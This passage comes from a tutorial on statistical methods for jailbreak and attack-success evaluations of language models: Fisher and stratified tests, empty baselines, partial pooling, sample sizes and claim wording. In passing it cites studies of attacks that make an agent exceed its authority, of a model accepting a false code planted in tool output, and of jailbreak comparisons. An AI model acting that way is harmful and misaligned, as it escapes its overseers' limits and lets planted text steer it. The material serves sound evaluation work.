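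In the running example, the regression has one coefficient for α, 11 for the other models, five for the attacks and 55 for the interactions. That makes 72 coefficients for 72 cells, so the regression only reproduces the observed rates. (It can't estimate the prompt term, because the evaluator used each prompt once.) Leaving out the interactions leaves 17 coefficients. The evaluator can test all 55 interactions at once by comparing how well the two versions fit, but the usual large-sample test is unreliable with so few successes.

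Fitting one regression doesn't remove the need to allow for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits mixed models with a random effect for each prompt, and corrects its main tests, including the interaction between its two experimental factors, with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about 200 papers and used *Dunnett's test* to compare each model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It found no evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini. Dunnett's test compares several conditions with one baseline and allows for the correlation that the shared baseline creates. It would suit the five attacks on one model if the baseline weren't empty.

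### Testing one attack across all models

An evaluator who only wants to know whether an attack works across the tested models doesn't need the full regression. The *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test* compares attack with baseline within each model and then adds up the evidence. If x_i is the number of successes under attack on model i, and T_i is the total for its attack and baseline cells, the statistic for cells of 100 is

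(Σ(x_i − T_i/2))² / Σ(T_i(200 − T_i)/796).

The numerator measures how strongly successes are concentrated in the attack condition, and the denominator is the variance expected if the attack had no effect. The statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose an attack succeeds twice on each of the twelve models and every baseline has no successes. Each model's Fisher test gives a p-value of 0.50, but the combined statistic is 24.1, with a p-value of about 0.000001. If the attack does nothing, both of a model's successes fall in the attack cell with probability 0.249, and this happens on all twelve models with probability 0.249¹². Doubling that gives the p-value for the exact version of the combined test, about 0.0000001.

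Adding the twelve tables together would give a similar result here, but it can mislead when the numbers of trials differ. Suppose one model complies with 20% of requests and another with 1%, with or without the attack. If the evaluator runs 300 attack trials and 100 baseline trials on the first model, and the reverse on the second, the expected totals are 61/400 under attack and 23/400 in the baseline. The attack appears to nearly triple the success rate, even though it has no effect on either model.

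The stratified test is enough when the evaluator expects the attack to shift most models' rates in the same direction and doesn't need to say which models it affects. It reduces the 60 comparisons to five, one per attack, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01. A significant result shows that the attack has an effect on at least one model. The test can miss effects when increases on some models cancel out decreases on others. It also assumes that the models' tables are independent. If all twelve models had received the same 100 prompts, the 24 successes might all come from the same two prompts.

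### What empty cells do to the estimates

Logistic regression normally uses *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. For a cell with 0/100 successes and a success rate of p, the probability of the data is (1 − p)^100. This keeps rising as p approaches zero, so the best-fitting log-odds are minus infinity. Every baseline in the running example has zero successes, so the estimated effect of any attack with at least one success is infinite.

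Software stops the search at a large finite number. If it stops at −20, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2,200. The attack with 14/100 successes then appears to have no detectable effect, because its p-value is close to 1, although Fisher's test gives 0.00007. In a published table, a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error is a sign of this problem.

A *likelihood-ratio test* compares the fit with and without the attack term, and doesn't use that standard error. But its usual p-value is a large-sample approximation. For 5/100 against 0/100, this approximation greatly overstates the evidence, giving 0.008 where Fisher's test gives 0.059 and Boschloo's gives 0.044.

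*Firth's penalty* makes the estimates finite by adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. The information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. In a regression with a separate coefficient for every cell, this is the same as adding half a success and half a failure to each cell. The estimate for 0/100 becomes 0.5/101, or 0.5%, and the attack with 14/100 multiplies the odds by about 34. The simple 95% interval for that factor runs from 2 to about 570, so the size of the ratio is very uncertain when the baseline is empty. The added half-successes also accumulate in any average over the fitted rates, where forty empty cells would contribute 20 successes that were never observed.

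With a *weakly informative prior*, the evaluator specifies a rough range for the rate before seeing the data. For example, a normal prior for the log-odds with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a 95% probability that the rate is between 0.1% and 26%. With that prior, the most probable log-odds after a result of 0/100 correspond to a rate of about 0.5%, about the same as with Firth's penalty.

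### Pulling the cells towards their average

With *partial pooling*, the evaluator uses the other cells to judge which rates are plausible for each cell. The method treats the true rates as draws from a common distribution, whose centre and spread the evaluator estimates from the grid. In a logistic regression, this means making the interactions a random effect too. The version below uses a beta distribution instead because it needs only arithmetic.

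Suppose that of the fifty attack cells with at most five successes, 18 have none, 14 have one, nine have two, five have three, three have four and one has five. With the ten larger counts, that makes 150 successes in 6,000 trials, an average of 2.5%. If μ is this average and s is the strength of the pooling, the pooled estimate for x successes in n trials is

(x + s × μ) / (n + s).

In effect, each cell gets s extra trials with the average success rate. We can estimate s from the grid. If all 60 cells had the same true rate, the counts would have a variance of about 2.4. The actual variance is about 10.3, or 4.2 times as large. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, this ratio should be 1 + (n − 1)/(s + 1), which gives s = 30.

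| Successes in 100 | Observed rate | Pooled, s = 10 | Pooled, s = 30 | Pooled, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 6% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| 14 | 14% | 13.0% | 11.3% | 8.3% |

With s = 30, the estimate for 14/100 falls to 11.3%. Gelman, Hill and Yajima recommend this kind of correction for extreme results. The estimates for the two cells from the start of this section become 5.2% and 4.4%, and the probability that the first has the higher true rate is only about 61%.

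The fewer successes a cell has, the more its estimate depends on s. Raising s from 10 to 100 lowers the estimate for a cell at 14/100 by about a third, but multiplies the estimate for a cell with no successes by more than five. Sixty cells with 150 successes in total are enough to give a reasonable idea of s. If the grid has only a handful of successes, the result depends mostly on the evaluator's prior for the spread, and the evaluator should report the estimates under several priors.

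The baselines shouldn't go into the same pool as the attack cells. Pooling the two would raise the baseline estimates and lower the attack estimates, which would shrink the effect the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Six models on the same questions

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows what a single regression can add and how easily it goes wrong. Mandujano Reyes first simulated 2,000 experiments in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of the experiments. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%, and a single overall test of whether any of the models differed gave a false positive in 5.2%.

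Six independent tests would have given 26%. Each model appears in three of the six pairs, and this overlap alone lowers the rate to about 20% in large samples. Mandujano Reyes attributes the reduction partly to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' results on the same questions, but that correlation isn't needed to explain it.

He then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

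Mandujano Reyes notes that pairing the answers by question barely mattered before correction, since unpaired tests also found five differences. Pairing matters more after Bonferroni correction, when three differences remain significant with paired tests but only one does with unpaired tests calculated from his published standard errors.

His first mixed model had a random effect for subject but none for question. It gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two AI models, about the same as if they had answered different questions. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired tests. All six AI models answered every subject, so differences between subjects already cancelled out when he compared the models. Differences between individual questions stayed in the unexplained variance until he added the question term, which reduced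 that variance from 0.183 to 0.127. The two standard errors come from √(2 × variance/1,497).

Two of the three differences remained significant in the corrected regression. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a case where two defensible procedures give different results. The third difference would have been significant under Holm's method, which sets the threshold for the third-smallest p-value at 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

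These regressions are linear, not logistic, and treat each answer as a number, 0 or 1. He recommends checking such results with a logistic mixed model or a rank-based test, and reports a rank-based test that agreed. The linear approximation is reasonable at 24% to 29% accuracy, where the answers of all six models have similar variance. It would be poor for an attack grid. In the running example, a linear regression with one common variance would give every attack cell a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the standard error for the cell with 14/100 should be 3.5 points.

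### Government work on mixed models

In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. They distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the questions tested, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on all similar questions. They evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

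The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. NIST claims this extra precision only for regressions that describe the data well. It acknowledges that the precision requires additional assumptions, and says the regressions provide some ways to check them.

The regressions also show patterns that can't be seen in averages. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, they answered repeated questions more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. The same breakdown for an attack would show how much an attacker could gain by retrying.

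The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has released a software package for Bayesian regressions with partial pooling. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the package in three analyses of real data. The first estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). The second compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests did.

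Luettgau and colleagues compare bars of one standard error with their pooled model's 95% intervals, and say the usual standard errors are misleadingly narrow. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 to get 95% intervals gives practically the same intervals as theirs for the domains and benchmarks they report, so with thousands of questions the pooling made almost no difference.

The third analysis used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Agents usually succeeded on every attempt at a task or on none. A beta-binomial regression, which lets the success rate vary between tasks, therefore had better estimated predictive accuracy than an ordinary binomial one. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at all three difficulty levels. It also helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones.

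Luettgau and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 at only one reasoning effort setting each, but the analysis also estimated the effect of effort for these models. With no second setting to compare, the estimates come essentially from the prior, so the fact that they are near zero isn't evidence that effort makes no difference to those models.

An evaluator who copied HiBayES's published priors to an attack grid could get strange results. HiBayES uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall log-odds, which puts 95% of its probability on rates between 12% and 88%. Applied directly to a single cell with 0/100, this prior would give a most probable log-odds corresponding to a rate of 3.4%, above the exact method's one-sided upper bound of 3.0%. The priors for the spread between domains favour values around 0.1. If the spread in the running example were fixed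 at 0.1, the estimates for 0/100 and 14/100 would be 2.4% and 2.8%. Data from sixty cells would raise the estimated spread well above 0.1, but data from five might not.

Luettgau and colleagues propose calling two models different if their intervals don't overlap and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The test for a difference is too strict, as comparing intervals by eye generally is. The test for equivalence has a more serious flaw, because small samples make it easier to pass. The interval for 3/10 runs from roughly 10% to 60%, so it contains the intervals for both 200/1,000 and 400/1,000. The model with 3/10 would be called equivalent to both of the others, even though those two clearly differ. Calculating an interval for the difference and comparing it with an equivalence margin avoids both problems.

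They also say that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed because one regression estimates everything together. But estimating the cells together counters the selection of extreme results only through pooling, which had almost no effect in their first two analyses. Unlike Holm's method, this approach also depends on a prior. If the prior describes the true rates well, a statement with 95% posterior probability is right about 95% of the time, even when the evaluator picks the most striking cells.

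*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML 2026, compared this approach with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. The approach's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. That stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because pooling makes estimates more stable even when it pulls them towards the wrong value.

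### Reasons to keep the separate tests

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) found that analysing two classifiers' results on many datasets together gave a lower estimation error than averaging the results on each dataset separately. Even when the average error falls, the estimate for one cell can still be far off, and that cell may be the one that matters in a safety evaluation.

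Pooling assumes that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one cell to differ from another. If an attacker designed one of the five attacks for a particular model, that assumption is false. If most attacks do nothing and a few work very well, a single bell-shaped common distribution will also tend to overestimate the success rates of the useless attacks and underestimate those of the strongest.

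The results are also harder to check. A reader with a calculator can verify a Fisher p-value from four counts, but checking a mixed model requires the data for individual responses, the code and some experience. Mandujano Reyes reports that an earlier draft of his study treated the discrepancy caused by the missing question term as a disagreement between two valid methods. He had also applied a Bonferroni correction to p-values that the software had already corrected. In another early version, the software estimated no clustering in data he had simulated with clusters. Bayesian software has its own checks, such as whether several independent runs of the fitting procedure reach the same answer. Those checks can show that the computation worked, but not that the regression describes the grid well.

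Pooling adds no direct evidence about a single cell. With s = 30, the upper limit of the 95% interval for 0/100 falls from 3.6% to 2.4%, entirely because of results for other configurations. Adding a dozen very safe models to the grid would lower the estimate for every vulnerable model, even though the vulnerable models hadn't changed. A developer or regulator deciding about one model could reasonably object to this.

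For the running example, the evaluator could use Holm's method for claims about individual cells and a stratified test for each attack across the twelve models. Pooled estimates are more useful for ranking the attacks or predicting the results of a second run. The evaluator should report them beside the original counts so readers can see how much the regression has changed each cell's estimated rate.

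## Choosing the number of trials and reporting the results

The running example has 100 trials per cell because that is a round number. The number an evaluator needs depends on the claim they want to make. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes a different calculation from showing that an attack raises the rate, and either kind of claim requires more trials when the evaluator makes 60 at once.

### Trials for an upper bound

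An earlier section used the number of trials in an empty cell to find an upper bound on its rate. An evaluator can solve the same equation for the number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below p, when no trial succeeds, takes

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.1% this gives 2,995 trials. If 60 such bounds must all hold together, 0.05/60 replaces 0.05 and every cell needs 7,087.

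| Rate to rule out | Trials without a success, one cell | Trials per cell, 60 bounds together |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 233 |
| 1% | 299 | 706 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,087 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 70,898 |

The plan fails if a single attempt succeeds, which can easily happen even when the claim is true. The chance of 2,995 trials without a success is only 22% if the true rate is 0.05%, and 74% if it is 0.01%. An evaluator who plans from the start to tolerate one success needs 4,742 trials for the same bound. Extending the run to 4,742 only after a success turns up gives the evaluator two chances to make the claim. If the true rate is 0.1%, this raises the probability of wrongly making the claim from 5% to 7.6%.

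A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if the attack would have failed on an unsafe model too. Kaur therefore recommends a *positive control*, a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, tested with the same procedure. An undefended system can serve a similar purpose when the evaluator is testing a defence. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks that would make an AI agent exceed its authority. The search succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without their defence and on none of the 30 with it. The 21 successes show that the search could find attacks. The paper also gives the Wilson interval for 0/30, which has an upper limit of 11.4%, so readers can see how much risk the result does not rule out.

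### Trials for a difference

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting an attack that succeeds 5% of the time on a model that never complies without it. The calculation has two steps:

1. Find the fewest successes that would be significant against an empty baseline. Fisher's test at the 5% level needs six.
2. Increase the number of trials until a cell with a true rate of 5% has at least six successes 80% of the time. With 156 trials the probability is 79.7%, and with 157 it is 80.2%.

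With a Bonferroni correction for 60 comparisons, the attack must succeed at least 11 times for a significant result in cells of up to 178 trials, and at least 12 times in larger cells. The second step then gives 294 trials per cell. With the example's 100 trials per cell, the power is 1.1%.

| True rate under attack, baseline 0% | Trials per cell, one test | Trials per cell, Bonferroni over 60 |
|---|---|---|
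| 10% | 78 | 135 |
| 5% | 157 | 294 |
| 2% | 394 | 737 |
| 1% | 790 | 1,476 |

A baseline rate above zero raises these numbers quickly. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the trials per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 belongs to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting 5% against a baseline of 1% takes about 280 trials by this formula, and about 330 with Fisher's test, which is stricter. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670, as Kaur also calculates. By contrast, 299 clean trials are enough to show that a rate is below 1%. Of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined, seven have enough prompts for that bound, but none has enough to detect the halving.

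The approximation is unreliable when one rate is zero. When the rates are 0% and 5%, it gives about 150 trials for one test and 330 with a Bonferroni correction, while the exact numbers are 157 and 294. Chandrahas's evalci package uses a similar approximation for its default power calculation, but it can also simulate experiments.

A sample-size formula can also give too small a number if it treats a measured baseline as known. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares how often automated judges flip their verdicts with how often they change them on a plain rerun. It calculates that 185 items are enough to detect a flip rate of 10% when reruns alone change 5% of verdicts. Detecting an excess of three points would take 477 items, and the paper reports that only one of its models had that many. The formula treats the 5% as known, but the study had to measure it. If flips and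 rerun changes were unrelated, detecting the five-point excess would take about 430 items. The paper calls its formula conservative, which is true only if the items that flip also tend to be the ones that change on a rerun.

### Spending a fixed budget

For 80% power to detect an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, after Bonferroni correction, the running example would need 294 trials in each of its 72 cells, or 21,168 responses instead of 7,200. If that is too many, the evaluator can test fewer cells. Four models, each tested under five attacks and a baseline, make 24 cells, so the original 7,200 responses allow 300 trials in each. With only 20 comparisons to correct for, the power is 94%, but the evaluator learns nothing about the other eight models.

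With a confirming run, the evaluator can still test all twelve models in the first run. It works better to rerun every attack cell with at least three successes than only the ten significant cells, as the previous sections suggested, because an attack with a true rate of 5% has an 88% chance of reaching three successes but only a 38% chance of being significant. In the version of the grid used for partial pooling, 19 attack cells had at least three successes. Rerunning them and their baselines with 300 fresh prompts each takes at most 9,300 responses, for a total of at most 16,500 across both runs. If rerun, an attack with a true rate of 5% has a 94% chance of being significant after Bonferroni correction over 19 comparisons, so its overall chance of being detected is 82%. The first run needs no correction because the evaluator takes no p-values from it.

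Within a cell, new prompts are usually a better buy than repeated responses. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this with 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under two prompt templates. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of a score is

(variance between problems + variance within a problem / R) / N.

More runs shrink only the second term. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model, because on average about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

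Repeating runs makes more sense when a new problem is expensive to write or check. From the formula, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 responses, the point where the ideal number of runs passes one. But runs come in whole numbers, so on their figures a second run of every problem beats buying more problems only when a problem costs about seven responses or more. They used a low temperature, and repeats would be worth more at a higher one. They also recommend two or three runs per problem in a small pilot, since one run can't show how much a model varies.

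*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar result with a third option, rewording the prompt. Its plan, based on a pilot, used all 200 available items before adding new wordings. Making every call three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 responses between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On a coding benchmark, their intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling, which would need roughly twice as many responses to match them. Neither result comes from a grid of near-zero rates, where a pilot may contain too few successes to show how to divide the responses.

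### Error bars

An error bar needs a label that states what it shows, its confidence level, and the units it was computed over. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo lists recent charts that lack some of this information. Scale AI reported scores plus or minus an unexplained number. Anthropic described its bars as bootstrap sampling within problems, but didn't say whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, that description means the bars also omit the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

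Error bars of one standard error can make noise look like a difference. For 12/100 and 5/100, they run from 8.8% to 15.2% and from 2.8% to 7.2%, so they don't overlap, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.13. 95% intervals are a better choice, though checking whether they overlap doesn't replace a test. The intervals for 0/100 and 6/100 overlap even though the difference is significant.

Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If each estimate has a margin of error of m, the intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 2m apart. The margin of error for the difference is only about 1.4m, so any gap between 1.4m and 2m is significant despite the overlap. When both cells use the same prompts, separate error bars are even less informative because they ignore the pairing. A chart meant to show whether attacks work should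 therefore plot each difference from the baseline with its own interval.

Arawjo also suggests letting the bar fade out beyond the 95% limits, so that readers don't treat the limit as a sharp cutoff. In experiments, Correll and Gleicher (2014) found that people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars. Their bars relied on a normal approximation that Arawjo's version avoids, so the evidence supports fading bars in general more than his particular design.

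### A table for publication

Five rows of the running example could look like this in a paper. The letters and numbers stand for named models and attacks.

| Configuration | Successes / independent prompts | Baseline | Rate, 95% interval | Increase in points, 95% interval | p | Holm p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, attack 1 | 14/100 | 0/100 | 7.9% to 22.4% | 14 (7.4 to 22.1) | 0.00007 | 0.004 |
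| Model B, attack 1 | 11/100 | 0/100 | 5.6% to 18.8% | 11 (5.0 to 18.6) | 0.0007 | 0.042 |
| Model C, attack 2 | 9/100 | 0/100 | 4.2% to 16.4% | 9 (3.4 to 16.2) | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Model D, attack 2 | 6/100 | 0/100 | 2.2% to 12.6% | 6 (1.1 to 12.5) | 0.029 | 1 |
| Model D, attack 3 | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0 (−3.7 to 3.7) | 1 | 1 |

The caption has to include the remaining details of the design and analysis: one response per prompt, fresh prompts in every cell, Clopper-Pearson intervals for rates, Newcombe intervals for differences, two-sided Fisher tests, and a Holm correction over all 60 comparisons with the baselines. It should also include the name of the judge, who checked the flagged responses, the fact that attacks on the same model share a baseline, and a reference to a file with all 72 cells.

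In the row with 6/100, the interval for the increase excludes zero but the corrected p-value is 1. Both are correct, because the interval covers that comparison alone, while the Holm correction accounts for the other 59. A reader who was interested in that one configuration before seeing the data can use the interval and the raw p-value.

If it is debatable which unit is independent, the evaluator can report the test for each plausible unit. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) compares a defence for AI agents with a simple allow-list, and reports p = 0.03 when it counts individual runs and p = 0.06 when it counts matched pairs. The second figure comes from an exact sign test in which every differing pair favoured the new defence. Five such pairs would give 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the comparison seems to depend on only five pairs, which a reader could not tell from the first p-value.

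Kaur proposes a much longer form, with 22 fields for each model and category of harm. Few evaluators are likely to fill it in, but the fields for the trial unit and the exact counts take no extra work. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

### Wording the claims

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. A *descriptive* claim states what happened in the test, an *inferential* claim extends it to a wider population, and an *evaluative* claim gives a verdict such as "safer". The faulty sentences below give a verdict based on the counts alone.

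| | Faulty | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Null result | Model D is robust to attack 3 (0% success, p = 1). | Attack 3 succeeded on none of 100 independent prompts against model D. For prompts of this kind and one attempt each, the rate could be as high as 3.0% (one-sided 95% bound). |
| Positive result | Ten of the 60 configurations are vulnerable (p < 0.05). | Three of 60 attack cells exceeded their baselines after Holm correction. The largest difference was 14/100 against 0/100. We selected it as the largest, so we expect a lower rate in a new run. |
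| Ranking | Model E (5%) is safer against attack 2 than model D (6%). | Attack 2 succeeded on 5 of 100 prompts with model E and 6 of 100 with model D. The difference of one point (95% interval −6.0 to 8.1) doesn't establish an order. |

Detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 6% with 80% power would take about 8,200 trials per cell, so an ordinary evaluation has too few trials to rank most neighbouring models at these rates.

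*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a null result carefully. One model made no unsupported claims in 512 responses, and the paper gives the exact upper bound on the rate, 0.58%. The responses came from 256 prompt templates, each run twice, and counting templates instead of responses would double the bound to 1.2%. The 0.58% bound is probably close to right, because a second model made 33 unsupported claims on 31 templates, so only two templates failed both times. The paper also examines whether new evidence repairs an unsupported claim, and it reports the first model's repair rate as undefined rather than zero because that model had no unsupported claims to repair.

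Another paper by the same author, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), shows how to limit a claim when the results are mixed. Bronder tested whether Claude Opus 5 would accept a false colour code more readily from a tool's output than from its own earlier message. In an exploratory run, the model accepted the code from the tool in 14 of 24 trials and from its own message in 0 of 22. Bronder reported no p-value for this difference. He then chose the test in advance and ran the experiment again, and the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0047. The difference appeared again, but the model accepted the tool's code half as often as it had four days earlier.

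A third study compared the tool's output with ordinary text that the user had announced beforehand. Bronder chose 60 trials per condition to give 80% power under stated assumptions. The model accepted the false code in 57 of 60 trials from the tool and in all 60 from the text, so the test found no evidence that the tool had a stronger effect (p = 1). Bronder writes, "This is not an equivalence result", meaning that it does not show the two are equally persuasive, and restricts the findings to one model and one artificial task.

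### How much of a ranking survives

In the September 2026 audit discussed earlier, Sarkar resampled the prompts used to rank eight models, and only the bottom two reliably kept their ranks.

The top-ranked model had results for only three prompts, while the second had 22. Sarkar did not correct for the 28 comparisons implied by the table because the study was not designed to support them. He suggests reading such a table as three groups: clearly reproducible, clearly not, and undetermined. Requiring a model to keep its exact rank is strict, since even swapping places with a neighbour counts as a change. Sarkar therefore treats the resampling result as a diagnostic and considers confidence intervals for ranks more principled.

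More prompts don't necessarily settle the order of the models. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved with 99 problems per model.

Resampling also misses the effect of how the evaluator ran or analysed the experiment. Sarkar had measured some models more than once and needed a rule for merging the results. Switching to another reasonable rule changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved three of them in the ranking. The effect can be larger in a jailbreak comparison. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that an attack that rewrites the request beat one based on nested fiction by 32 percentage points on the model Vicuna. The rewriting attack trailed by 50 points after they changed the number of responses each attack could use and limited the rewriting attack to a single search. An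 evaluator who publishes a ranking should therefore report how it changes under other reasonable choices. The raw responses are also worth keeping, because four of Sarkar's eight models were withdrawn within ten weeks and nobody can run them again.

### Questions for a reader who has only the paper

1. What counted as a success, who or what judged it, and did the same judge grade the baseline?
2. Did the attack and the baseline get the same number of attempts per request?
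3. How many independent prompts or tasks lie behind each rate?
4. Could the comparison have reached significance at all? With two equal cells of at least 25 trials and fewer than six successes in total, a two-sided Fisher test can't go below 0.05.
5. How many comparisons did the researchers make, including any they dropped, and does the correction cover them?
6. Does the text treat a null result as proof of safety, or a small lead as a ranking?
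7. Did anyone repeat the selected results on new prompts?

Readers can often calculate a p-value themselves. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each, and say explicitly that they don't claim the differences are significant. On Llama 2, they report a success rate of 0.18 for GCG, as judged by a Qwen3 model, and 0 for the unmodified requests.

The first step is to turn the rates back into counts: 0.18 × 50 = 9, so the comparison is 9/50 against 0/50. (A product far from a whole number would suggest that the researchers had dropped some trials or averaged several responses.) For equal cells and an empty baseline, Fisher's p-value is twice a product with one fraction per success:

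2 × 50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × … × 42/92 = 0.0026.

For any other table, the reader can enter the successes and failures in a statistics program. In R, the command for comparing 9 successes in 50 trials with 0 in 50 is `fisher.test(matrix(c(9, 41, 0, 50), 2))`.

The result is borderline after correction for multiple comparisons. The grid contains 24 comparisons with a baseline, so Bonferroni multiplies the p-value by 24 and gives 0.063. Ten of the other comparisons under the same judge have smaller p-values, so Holm multiplies it by 14 and gives 0.037. But every cell used the same 50 requests, and the paired test gives 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.0039, which becomes about 0.055 after multiplying by 14.

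The choice of judge makes a much larger difference. For the same attack on the same model, keyword matching counted 17 successes in 50 and a trained classifier counted two, while the baseline stayed at zero under both. The uncorrected Fisher p-value is 0.000003 with keyword matching and 0.49 with the classifier.
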